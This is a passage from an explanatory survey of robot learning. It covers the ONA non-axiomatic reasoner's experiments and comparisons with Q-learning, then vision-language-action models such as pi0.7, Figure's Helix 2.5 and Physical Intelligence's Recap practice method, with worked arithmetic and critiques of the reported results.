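units of evidence, where $\Delta t$ is the number of steps between them and $\beta$ is a setting below 1. With $\beta = 0.8$, for example, a result that follows at once gives a new link a confidence of 0.45, and one that follows after five steps gives it 0.21. This is how ONA decides which of several recent actions deserves the credit for a success.

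Uncertainty also builds up along a chain of subgoals. When ONA joins two links, it multiplies their frequencies, and the confidence of the result is $f_1 f_2 c_1 c_2$. If each link has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.8, and the goal and the present observation are treated as certain, one link gives an expectation of 0.82, two give 0.66, three give 0.57 and four give 0.52. The four-link result is barely better than having no evidence, and the shortest plans in the 1971 STRIPS tests had four steps. ONA can make longer plans, but only from links that have almost never failed.

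### The tests of 2020

Hammer and Lofthouse ran ONA on a varied set of small problems without changing its settings. In the longest test, it played Pong for 24 hours. It learned in less than ten seconds and made 156.6 hits per miss, returning about 99.4% of the balls. The older version of OpenNARS needed two minutes to learn and made 2.5 hits per miss, returning about 71%. The tests were not identical, because ONA played with a ball about twice as fast and had a "stop" command that the older program lacked. Hammer and Lofthouse consider ONA's version harder, so the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how large it is from these two ratios.

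In another test, ONA answered questions about drawn shapes, such as "What is left of the unfilled circle?". A neural network, rather than ONA, recognised the shapes and passed their types and positions to ONA as statements. ONA answered correctly 80% of the time over ten trials, each of which had 20 example inputs and lasted about nine seconds.

The test closest to robotics involved three switches and two operations, "goto" and "activate". ONA observed a user activating two of the switches. It learned that "goto" leads to being at a switch, and that "activate" then turns the switch on. When the user asked for the third switch to be on, ONA went to it and activated it, although it had no experience with that switch. It could do this because it had replaced the switches' names with a variable, a kind of generalisation that Fikes and Nilsson had only planned for STRIPS.

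ONA also solved a puzzle in which the only way to turn a screw is to melt a toothbrush and reshape it. It found the answer within 30 inference steps, while the older program often needed 100,000 or more. People had supplied the facts about toothbrushes and plastic, so the puzzle tested reasoning rather than learning from action.

### Against Q-learning

Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method from 1989, is a natural comparison for ONA. In its simplest form, it stores a value for each combination of situation and action and adjusts these values according to the rewards that follow. Hammer gave both programs the same events in three games and ran each program ten times on each version of a game, with 10,000 steps per run. The table gives average results at the end of the runs.

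| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | hits per shot | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with "stop" | share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without "stop" | share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid | food items collected | 91 | 87 |

Only the second row shows a clear difference. (For the grid robot, Hammer's text gives Q-learning a slight lead at the end, which contradicts his figures.) Q-learning assumes that the current situation and action are enough to determine what happens next. In Pong with "stop", they aren't, because a bat that has received no new command may be standing still or still moving. The Q-learner never learned to use "stop", while ONA learned it in seven of ten runs. A Q-learner that also received the direction of the bat should not have this problem, but Hammer did not include one. ONA's three failures also suggest some caution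 about the 24-hour result, since one long, successful game is little evidence of how often learning succeeds.

Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, ran a wider comparison of ONA and Q-learning on seven standard tasks, with ten runs of 100,000 steps each. Q-learning did better at walking along a cliff, driving a taxi and playing Flappy Bird. ONA did better on all four versions of Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into a hole. In the two slippery versions, a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise to one side. ONA solved both of these, but Q-learning did not solve them reliably.

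Part of this pattern may come from the set-up. ONA received an event only when it completed a task, while the Q-learner received every reward and penalty, so on the cliff only the Q-learner got a signal that falling was bad. On the lake, the Q-learner was probably the one at a disadvantage. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon gave it a single learning rate of 0.7 for all seven tasks, so each new outcome replaced 70% of the old estimate. The same move on the lake can have three different results, which makes such estimates fluctuate. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon accept that other settings might have helped. ONA automatically gives a new outcome less weight the more evidence a link already has, which is an advantage for a system that has to work on unfamiliar tasks without anyone to tune it.

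Some evidence also suggests that ONA's kind of learning survives a change of conditions. In Eberding's *Comparison of Machine Learners on an ABA Experiment Format* (2022), several learners had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The settings then changed and later changed back. Only NARS performed about as well in the last phase as in the first.

Hammer prefers links to a table of values mainly because links don't depend on the goal. A Q-learner's values describe how good an action is for one reward, so it has to learn them again for a new goal. ONA's link from "left" to "ball aligned" remains true whatever the goal. As with STRIPS, a user should be able to change the behaviour just by stating a new goal. But both comparisons with Q-learning kept the goal fixed, so they did not test this argument.

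### Conditioning experiments

Robert Johansson, a psychologist at Stockholm University, tests ONA with methods that psychologists developed for animals. In operant conditioning, the consequences of an action change how an animal behaves later. For instance, a thirsty rat can learn to turn around when techno plays and to press a lever when classical music plays, if water follows the right response. *Machine Psychology* (Johansson, 2024) reports three experiments of this kind, with semantic inference switched off so that ONA could use only its sensorimotor part.

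In the first, two symbols, A1 and A2, appeared on the left and right, and ONA had to choose the side with A1. It made random choices at first and received feedback after each one. It was correct on every trial from the second block of 12 onwards, even after the feedback stopped.

The second experiment reversed the rule halfway through, so that A2 became the right choice. This is harder for a system that accumulates evidence, because the old habit should persist for a while. If each success or failure counts as one unit, a link with 24 successes and no failures falls to 0.50 only after 24 failures. If another action, tried at random, has succeeded once in the meantime, eight failures are enough for that action to replace it. ONA had 48 trials to learn the new rule. It was correct in 75% of the last 12, and in 91.7% of the trials without feedback that followed.

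In Johansson's figures for one link, a single failure lowered the frequency from 0.98 to 0.74 but raised the confidence from 0.41 to 0.48, because a failure is also evidence. The expectation therefore fell only from about 0.70 to 0.62.

In the third experiment, the right choice depended on a third symbol, the sample. ONA had to choose B1 if the sample was A1, and B2 if it was A2. Suppose A1 is the sample, B1 is on the right, and ONA happens to choose right. From this one success it forms several links. The full link is "if A1 is the sample and B1 is on the right, choose right". Simpler links, such as "if A1 is the sample, choose right", start with higher confidence because they involve fewer events. On a later trial B1 is on the left, and ONA follows the simple link, chooses right and is wrong. Over many such trials the simple links fail repeatedly and the full link never does, so ONA comes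 to follow the full link. ONA exceeded 75% correct after two blocks of training and reached 100% in the final test.

This usefully demonstrates how ONA refines a rule without editing it. But every stimulus arrived as a finished statement, such as "B1 is on the right", and ONA received two or three of these per trial, all relevant or nearly relevant to the task. The rat has to work out that the music matters and that the smell of the box and the time of day don't.

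### From actions to relations

Johansson's larger aim is to get from conditioning to abstract thought. He draws on Relational Frame Theory, a psychological theory that says language and reasoning depend on a learned skill of relating things in ways not determined by their physical properties. Someone who hears that espresso is stronger than americano, and americano stronger than café au lait, can conclude that café au lait is weaker than espresso without tasting any of them. If people develop this skill by learning from the consequences of actions, then a system with only sensorimotor reasoning at its core might be trained to do at least some abstract reasoning.

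In *Arbitrarily Applicable Same/Opposite Relational Responding with NARS*, Johansson, Hammer and Lofthouse (2025) tested whether the system could work out "same" and "opposite" relations it had not been taught. They first trained it on one set of symbols, including examples of how relations reverse and combine. Then they introduced new symbols and trained it to treat A1 as the same as B1 and C1, and as the opposite of B2 and C2. Finally, they tested it on pairs it had never been trained on, such as B2 and C2, which should be the same because both are the opposite of A1. The system received no feedback during these tests and chose correctly in every trial, while guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

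To get this result, the researchers had to add a mechanism they call acquired relations. When ONA correctly matches X1 with Y1, the mechanism records a statement such as "X1 is the same as Y1". ONA can then form general rules with variables, for example that if one thing is the same as a second, and the second is the opposite of a third, then the first is the opposite of the third. A program with such a rule can apply it to new symbols such as B2 and C2, so a perfect score is less surprising than it would be for an animal or a neural network. The interesting result is that ONA formed the rule from feedback on its choices, although learning links between actions and outcomes was not enough without the added mechanism to turn them into relations. The experiment did not involve a body, so it supports the idea that acting and getting feedback can teach abstract relations, but not the idea that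 the acting has to be physical.

As a next step, Johansson (2025), in *Modeling arbitrarily applicable relational responding with the non-axiomatic reasoning system*, considers a system that has learned to clap when it sees B1 and wave when it sees B2. The system should then also clap for C1, because C1 is the same as B1, and wave when C1 appears with the cue "opposite". Johansson derives these responses by hand from the rules of the logic and says he has not implemented them. Both studies also gave the system only two options, so it could choose correctly by ruling one out instead of recognising the other. Johansson lists tasks with more options among the tests still to do.

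### Robots and the conversion into symbols

ONA has controlled physical robots, but only in modest demonstrations. OpenNARS's *ONA controlling Transbot* describes a small robot that can collect a bottle. It can also drive back to a chair it has seen, if it remembers the location, when a user gives it the goal "chair on the left". The project's to-do list for this robot still included colour detection and feedback from the angle of the arm motor. A later version connects to ROS 2, a common software framework for robots. According to OpenNARS's *Releases* (2025), a demonstration with mobile robots was working in April 2025, while picking up and placing objects was still planned. These demonstrations show that the reasoner can run a sensorimotor loop on real hardware, but not how often it succeeds or how it compares with other controllers.

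Two more recent papers deal instead with getting knowledge into NARS as statements. Learning from its own actions was supposed to reduce a robot's need for such statements. *DriftScript* (2026) offers an easier way to write Narsese, the formal language of NARS, because the difficulty of Narsese keeps non-specialists from using the system. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026), ONA runs reasoning problems translated from ordinary English, and the benchmark keeps only the translations for which ONA produces the expected answer.

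The tasks used to measure ONA are also very small. Hammer's Pong has three events and four possible commands (counting "do nothing"), so a learner has twelve combinations to try. The grid robot has 24. A learner moving at random can try them all in seconds. An arm with seven joints that can each turn by any amount has far too many possible movements for that, unless somebody first divides them into a few named operations like "goto".

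The same goes for the senses. ONA cannot take in numbers without some preparation, so in Flappy Bird, Beikmohammadi and Magnússon turned the two distances that describe the bird's position into a name such as "138_-4". ONA treats each name as an unrelated label, so it has to learn everything it knows about "138_-4" again for "138_-5", although the bird is in almost the same place. "Ball left" works much better, but it works because a person who understood Pong decided that only the ball's direction matters.

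ONA therefore fixes only half of the problem with STRIPS. On the carpet where boxes stick, ONA would soon learn that pushing a box moves it only perhaps 60% of the time, and it might then prefer another method. But if its sensory input doesn't include the carpet, it can't find out that the carpet is the reason, however many boxes it pushes. To discover that, a system has to learn from the camera images themselves which differences matter.

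## Models that turn images and instructions into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in whole camera images, so nobody has to decide in advance which events it will receive. When boxes stick on a carpet, the images show the carpet, and the model can learn to link that texture with harder pushes if its training data contain enough carpets.

A good example is $\pi_{0.7}$, which the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues describe it in *π0.7* as one network that folds laundry, makes espresso and peels vegetables without extra training for each task.

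### From pixels to motor commands

This is how $\pi_{0.7}$ gets from a picture of a kitchen to a moving arm:

1. The robot supplies up to four camera images: a front view, one from each wrist and sometimes a rear view. Each camera can also supply up to six frames of history, a second apart. The joints report their current and recent positions.
2. A prompt gives the task, such as "peel vegetables", and often the current subtask, such as "pick up the peeler". It can also include labels and pictures of the desired result.
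3. A vision-language model (VLM) processes all of this. It is Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had already learned from images and text before it had anything to do with robots.
4. A smaller network called the action expert, with 860 million parameters, reads the VLM's internal activations and produces an action chunk of 50 commands, usually target positions for the joints.
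5. A simple controller drives the motors towards those targets.

Most of Physical Intelligence's robots carry out 50 commands per second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot uses only the first 15 or 25 commands before it switches to a newer chunk. New images therefore affect its movement every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A cup on a belt moving at 5 cm per second travels up to 2.5 cm in that time. The model takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute a chunk, and the arm keeps moving while it does. To prepare the model for this, Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training.

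The training objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_D\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $D$ for the training data, $a_{t:t+H}$ for the next chunk of actions, $o_{t-T:t}$ for the recent observations and $C_t$ for the prompt. Training is a form of imitation learning that adjusts the parameters to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the prompt and what the robot had sensed. The formula has no term for whether the task succeeded or how the world changed next.

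### Flow matching with a single number

People do the same task in different ways, which is a problem for a model that copies them. Suppose a vase stands straight ahead of the gripper. Half of the demonstrators pass it 10 cm to the right (+10) and half pass it 10 cm to the left (−10). A network trained to minimize squared error when predicting a single number does best by predicting the average, which is 0, so the robot hits the vase.

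Flow matching avoids this by teaching the network to turn random numbers into actions. One training step for the vase looks like this:

1. Take a demonstrated action $a$, say +10.
2. Draw a random number $\epsilon$ from a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Say it is 4.
3. Pick a random fraction $s$ between 0 and 1 and mix the two numbers: $x = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,a$. With $s = 0.5$, $x$ is 7.
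4. Give the network $x$ and $s$, along with the images and the prompt, and train it to predict $a - \epsilon$, which is 6. This is the velocity that would carry a point from the random number to the action in one unit of time.

The network receives the 7 but not the +10 or the 4, and other pairs of numbers could also have produced a 7. The best it can do is predict the average velocity of all those pairs, which works out as

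$$v = \frac{m - x}{1 - s}$$

where $m$ is the average demonstrated action, weighted by how likely each action is to have led to this $x$.

To produce an action, the robot's computer draws a new random number and follows the predicted velocities. $\pi_{0.7}$ does this in five steps. The table shows what a perfectly trained network would do with the vase if the random number were 4.0.

| Step | $s$ | $m$ | Velocity | Position after the step |
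|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | −2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 12.4 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 24.0 | 10.0 |

At first the point drifts towards the middle, because a random number carries no information about which side the demonstrator chose. As $s$ grows, a point slightly to the right becomes much more likely to belong to a demonstration on the right, and the last two steps carry it to +10. By the same arithmetic, a point starting at −4.0 would end at −10. So the network produces paths round each side of the vase about equally often, and almost never a path in between.

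A real chunk has many more numbers. A robot with two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, needs 14 numbers per command, or 700 for 50 commands. The action expert adjusts all 700 together so that the early commands don't send the arms left while the later ones send them right.

### Keeping action training out of the VLM

When a network makes an error in training, an algorithm works out how much each parameter contributed and in which direction to change it. These corrections are called gradients. The action expert takes the VLM's activations as input, so its gradients would normally flow back and change the VLM's parameters too.

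Physical Intelligence uses a method called knowledge insulation to keep the action expert's gradients from reaching the VLM. The action expert can still use everything the VLM computes. The VLM learns about movement through a separate training task. Software compresses each recorded action chunk into a short series of tokens (the units in which language models process text), and the VLM learns to predict these tokens much as it would predict words. Ai and colleagues call token prediction the more stable of the two training signals. When the robot is running, only the action expert produces movements.

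The model's understanding of language and objects comes from the VLM. One test instruction was to pick up "the object I would use to eat soup". A network that has learned about soup from the web can connect this phrase with a spoon, unless training on robot arms has damaged the connection.

### Why labels make poor data useful

Robot companies collect a lot of bad data, including fumbled demonstrations and recordings of earlier models failing. *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* describes how Figure, a humanoid robot company, excluded slow, missed and failed demonstrations from the training data for its parcel-sorting robots but kept those in which people corrected a mistake.

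Ai and colleagues keep the bad episodes in the training data. They give each episode a quality score from 1 to 5 and a speed, which is its length rounded to the nearest 500 time steps. Human annotators also mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp. During training, these labels go into the prompt, which might read "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false."

Suppose 60 recordings show a clean grasp of a drawer handle and 40 show a fumble. A model without labels learns the mixture:

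$$p(a \mid o) = 0.6\,p(a \mid o, \text{clean}) + 0.4\,p(a \mid o, \text{fumble})$$

If 40% of the demonstrations in a training set contain fumbles, a model that learns to imitate them accurately without quality labels will also fumble 40% of the time. Labels let a model learn the clean and fumbled demonstrations separately, so the user can ask for clean movement. At run time, the prompt for $\pi_{0.7}$ always specifies a quality score of 5, no mistakes, and a speed that only the fastest 15% or so of the recorded episodes reached.

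Failed episodes are still useful because they help reduce compounding errors. They contain many situations that good demonstrators never got into, and they often show someone recovering from them. Because the mistake label applies to a segment rather than the whole episode, a good recovery after a bad grasp can count as good behaviour.

The software can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. It computes the movement with and without them, then adds a multiple of the difference to the labelled prediction. If the prediction for some number is 6 with the labels and 5 without them, a multiplier of 1.7 gives $6 + 1.7 \times (6 - 5) = 7.7$. Ai and colleagues used multipliers between 1.3 and 2.2 for tasks that need dexterity.

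They tested the labels by sorting their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They then trained eight models from scratch, using the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and all of it, each with and without labels. The models with labels kept improving as worse data was added, while adding data could make the models without labels worse. This is good evidence that the labels help, since nothing else differed between the two sets of models, though it covers only one task.

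The labels also let one model learn the skills of several specialized models. Physical Intelligence had previously used reinforcement learning to train a separate model for each of several tasks. $\pi_{0.7}$ learned partly from recordings of those models performing their tasks. It nearly matched them at making espresso, and it completed more laundry and cardboard boxes per hour than they did.

### Unfamiliar kitchens and unusual requests

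All those tasks were in the training data. To find out how far the skills carry over, Ai and colleagues took robots to four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received a series of three to six instructions, such as putting things away or cleaning up a spill. $\pi_{0.7}$ followed a far larger share of the instructions than its predecessors $\pi_{0.5}$ and $\pi_{0.6}$.

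In a harder test, the robot had to do the opposite of what the training data showed. In the training recordings, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Because the scene alone predicts the action, a model can learn to ignore the instruction. In the test, the robot had to put seven dishes and utensils in the bin and five pieces of rubbish in the dish tub. The older models struggled, while $\pi_{0.7}$ largely followed the instruction. $\pi_{0.7}$ had also only seen food moved from the fridge to the microwave, and to do the reverse it needed generated pictures of each next stage as well as words.

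In another test, the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no robot data. It earned one point each for opening the air fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the air fryer. According to Ai and colleagues, just asking the robot to cook a sweet potato would not work, but a person could guide it through the task with instructions such as "open the air fryer with the left hand". The older models did very poorly even with this help.

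In this set-up the person puts the steps in order, as STRIPS did for Shakey, and $\pi_{0.7}$ supplies the movements. Ai and colleagues then replaced the person with a second model, trained on the spoken instructions from the coaching sessions, which chooses the next instruction from the camera images and the steps so far. On five new tasks, including the air fryer, the two models together did roughly as well as the coached robot, although nobody had steered an arm to teach the tasks.

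Ai and colleagues admit that it is hard to say how new these tasks were. Similar appliances appear in their videos of people and in robot data from other laboratories, and the data set is so large that parts of almost any skill may be in it under another name. They argue that generalising means recombining familiar parts. That is good enough for practical tasks such as cooking a potato, but the tests are weaker evidence of general intelligence, because they can't distinguish a system that only recombines what it has from one that could also learn something with no familiar parts.

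Ai and colleagues also trained one model without the most varied 20% of the robot data and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on new short tasks. Both models had equal amounts of data, so variety must have made the difference. When trained on all the data, $\pi_{0.7}$ often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

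### Folding shirts with the wrong arms

One of those new pairings was folding laundry with two UR5e industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had no recordings of these arms folding anything. It had recorded most of its folding on small, light arms that stand at one edge of the table, whereas the UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, stand at the sides and have different grippers.

For comparison, Ai and colleagues recruited ten of their most experienced teleoperators, who steer robots by remote control. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice, much of it on the light arms, but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. To count as a success, an attempt needed three folds, each within 5 inches of the intended line, and the top score for quality.

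| | Average progress through the task | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teleoperators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| $\pi_{0.7}$ | 85.6% | 80% |

(Thirty attempts can't quite give a rate of 80.6%, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. Presumably the number of attempts that counted was slightly different.)

With so few attempts, the teleoperators' true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, so the figures only support "roughly equal". The teleoperators would probably also have improved with an afternoon's practice. The result is still impressive because the robot didn't just replay the old movements. People using the light arms usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e arms, $\pi_{0.7}$ gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the position of those arms better.

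The model already had recordings of the UR5e arms doing other jobs, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, but none of them doing this task. So the experiment shows cross-embodiment transfer between bodies that the model already has data about, not transfer to a completely new body. For new bodies, Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that a small Google DeepMind model adapts to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

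### Learning from people's hands

If skills can transfer from one robot to another, they may also transfer from people to robots. Recordings of people are much cheaper than recordings of robots, but they lack motor commands. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues handled the missing commands by treating a person as another kind of robot.

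Researchers gave people a head camera and two wrist cameras. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted the hand's movements into the format used for a gripper's movements. The software could not reliably measure how far a hand was open, so $\pi_{0.5}$ had to learn to open and close the gripper from robot data alone. They then trained the model on an equal mix of human recordings and robot recordings of the most similar task. Each human recording contained something the robot recordings lacked.

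| Task | Found only in the human recordings | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | the kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | some of the objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | the rule of sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The human recordings totaled 14 hours. In the egg task, the robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons, and the people in effect showed it which carton to use. The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because people made the recordings in the same home where the robot was later tested.

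Kareer and colleagues found that the benefit of human recordings depended on how much varied robot data a model had already learned from. Models trained on none of that data, or a quarter of it, got no benefit. Those trained on three quarters or more gained a lot, and adding data from other kinds of robot increased the benefit further. The researchers also compared the models' internal activations for human and robot recordings. These formed separate clusters in models with little robot experience but overlapped in models with a lot, which suggests that the more experienced models represented picking up an egg in much the same way whether a hand or a gripper did it. This is a correlation, and the overlap may be a side effect of whatever made the human recordings useful.

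Figure has tried the same idea on a far larger scale. Koetsier (2026) writes in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* that the company pays people to film themselves doing chores for a data set called Index. Figure had already reported in *Project Go-Big* that a robot learned to navigate cluttered rooms from human video alone. In September 2026, it published results for Helix 2.5, a humanoid robot model that starts from random parameters and learns from Index before it learns any chore.

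Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test whether its robots could tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. It had collected no data in those homes, and the data used to teach the chores did not include the toys, towels or bedding used in the tests. Attempts received no credit for partial success, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (박정환, 2026) reports the results.

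| Chore | Requirement | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | all four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying up | all 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | pillows and duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's own text gives the first total as 9%.)

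The all-or-nothing scoring makes the robot look worse than it is and the improvement look bigger. If a robot has to put away 14 toys and has the same independent chance of success with each, a 40% chance of a perfect room means about a 94% chance per toy, and a 5% chance means about 81%. So the human data may have cut the failure rate per toy from 19% to 6%, which is a big improvement but less dramatic than a rise from 5% to 40%. For the towels, the same calculation gives a rise in the success rate per towel from 54% to 89%.

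The two versions had the same design, the same data for each chore and the same tests, so the human data must account for the difference. But the version without Index started from random parameters, whereas most VLAs, including $\pi_{0.7}$ and Figure's previous model, Helix 02, start from a VLM. The experiment therefore shows that human data are much better than a random start, but not whether they are better than a VLM. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) offers a looser comparison. It reports that Helix 2.5 matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data for each chore, even though Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where it worked.

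According to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), others in the industry say that the model doesn't generalise at all. That is hard to reconcile with 237 successes when it comes to new homes and new towels. But the critics have a point about new chores, because Figure trained a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, using examples of that chore from other places, and nobody tested the towel version on making a bed. The robots are also slow. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) notes that folding four towels took more than five minutes in Figure's video, though the robot did retry a failed grasp from a different angle.

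The results from the two companies seem to conflict. In Kareer and colleagues' experiment, human recordings did not help until the model had plenty of robot experience, while Helix 2.5 began with human recordings and benefited greatly. The most likely reason is the amount of data. Fourteen hours of recordings can add a rule about eggs to a model that already controls a gripper well, but are far too little to teach a model about handling objects in general. Index may be large enough for that. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by varying both kinds of data in one experiment.

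### Brooks's objection about touch

In September 2025, Rodney Brooks, who built the soda-can robot Herbert, objected that robots cannot learn dexterity without touch data. People use touch constantly when they handle things, and a video of a hand doesn't record what the hand feels.

$\pi_{0.7}$ makes it hard to maintain that robot arms can't do dexterous work without touch sensors. Its inputs are camera images, joint positions and the prompt, with no touch data. It slices courgettes, builds cardboard boxes, turns shirts inside out and locks the coffee holder into an espresso machine. Herbert needed an infrared beam between its fingers to detect a can, while $\pi_{0.7}$ has to rely mainly on its wrist cameras.

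It isn't completely without a sense of contact, though. The controllers in its arms push harder the further a joint is from its target, so roughly

$$\text{force} \approx k \times (\text{target position} - \text{actual position})$$

where $k$ is a fixed stiffness. If the software tells the gripper to close completely and it stops at 3 cm, something 3 cm wide is in the way, and the joint readings reveal this. It is a crude signal. It can show that the gripper is holding a cucumber, but probably not that the cucumber has begun to slip.

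The tasks are also somewhat forgiving. All the arms in these tests have grippers with two flat jaws, and a shirt fold can be 5 inches off. Brooks's objection is more plausible for hands with fingers, which hide the object from the camera and have to balance many small forces.

The best counterexample for hands is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2. Parada reports that it controls a whole humanoid robot, "from feet to fingertips". The robot can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. The model can also tie knots and seal ziplock bags using a five-fingered hand that can move in 22 independent ways. People often close bag seals by feel, but Parada doesn't say whether the model receives touch data from the hand. She also gives no success rates, so these demonstrations don't settle the question.

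Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a model that takes in fingertip readings and images from cameras in the palms, and connects these with finer tasks such as picking out single pills. Figure relies heavily on video, so its decision to add fingertip sensors is some evidence for Brooks's view. The sensors also make Helix 2.5 hard to use as evidence against him, because the data that was used to teach its robots to fold towels may have included touch.

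The results with human recordings fit a narrower version of his objection. In Kareer and colleagues' experiment, the robot learned from these recordings where things go and in what order, and to some extent how to move its arms. It could not learn from them when to close the gripper, let alone how hard to squeeze, and learned that from robots instead. For the egg and dresser tasks, human recordings were nearly as good as recordings from the robot that would do the job, but they were clearly worse for clearing a table of assorted objects.

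None of these studies trains the same robot hand on the same demonstrations with and without touch readings, which would be the obvious way to find out how much touch contributes. The experiment would have to include tasks where cameras help little, such as doing up a button under a collar or finding a key in a pocket.

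## Learning from a robot's own trials and from a single demonstration

Most robot models, including $\pi_{0.7}$, learn by copying recorded movements and stop learning once they are in use. If one of these robots drops a wet glass on Monday, it is just as likely to drop one on Tuesday, so a robot can have a body without learning from its own actions.

Some companies let their robots keep learning after the copying stage. Physical Intelligence has its robots practise a task and scores the results, while Generalist shows its robots a new task once and lets them try it.

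### How a robot practises making espresso

Physical Intelligence published $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call their training method Recap and test it on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. They begin by training a VLA on demonstrations of the task, so that it succeeds at least some of the time. A round of practice then goes like this:

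1. **Attempting.** The robot tries the task several hundred times. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong.
2. **Scoring.** People judge whether each attempt succeeded. For espresso, the robot has 200 seconds, and it fails if it drops the coffee holder or spills the coffee. Software converts the verdict into rewards: −1 for every time step, 0 at the end of a success and a large penalty at the end of a failure.
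3. **Predicting.** A second, smaller network called the value function learns from all the attempts so far. Given the camera images, it predicts how much reward is still to come. If success is certain, this is just minus the number of steps left.
4. **Labelling.** The software compares predictions 50 steps (one second) apart to find out whether the robot did better or worse than expected in that second.
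5. **Retraining.** The VLA trains on all the data, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in the prompt. From then on, the robot always works with the positive label.

The advantage in step 4 is

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward for each step and $V$ is the value function's prediction. Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs another 3,000 steps. If it predicts 2,950 a second later, the robot has made exactly the expected progress, and the advantage is $-50 - 2950 + 3000 = 0$. If it predicts 2,900, the advantage is +50. If the robot has just crumpled the shirt and the prediction goes up to 3,400, the advantage is −450.

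Amin and colleagues usually set the cut-off so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts got a positive label. For T-shirts and shorts they lowered the share to 10%, because the robot already succeeded most of the time but was slow.

Like the mistake labels in $\pi_{0.7}$'s training data, these labels apply to parts of an attempt rather than the whole. In one successful laundry attempt, the left arm swung up and crumpled a folded shirt before the robot recovered. In a failed attempt to take a water filter out of a fridge, the robot opened the door correctly but then knocked the filter over.

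Here, though, a learned prediction supplies the labels instead of a human annotator. Their effect on the policy follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a \mid o, \text{positive}) = \pi(a \mid o) \times \frac{p(\text{positive} \mid o, a)}{p(\text{positive} \mid o)}$$

Suppose the robot grips a shirt by the collar 70% of the time and by the hem 30%. If 30% of collar grips and 80% of hem grips get a positive label, then $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 45\%$ of all grips get one. With the positive label in its prompt, the robot will choose the hem $0.3 \times 0.8 / 0.45 = 53\%$ of the time. A second round starting from there, with the same labelling rates, would raise this to 75%.

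But if neither the robot nor its teachers ever tried gripping the sleeve, that grip has a probability of zero, and multiplying it by anything still gives zero. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots find new solutions only through randomness in the policy and human corrections.

### What the practice improved

Amin and colleagues mainly report throughput, the number of successes per hour, which combines speed and reliability. A robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time has a throughput of 16. Its throughput rises to 27 if it takes two minutes and succeeds 90% of the time.

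| Task | Two rounds of practice, each with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Success above 90%, throughput up 50% |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 attempts without corrections, 360 with | About 90% success at folding and at labelling, throughput doubled |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

Throughput for boxes fell after the first round of practice and rose only after the second. Practice also more than doubled throughput for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

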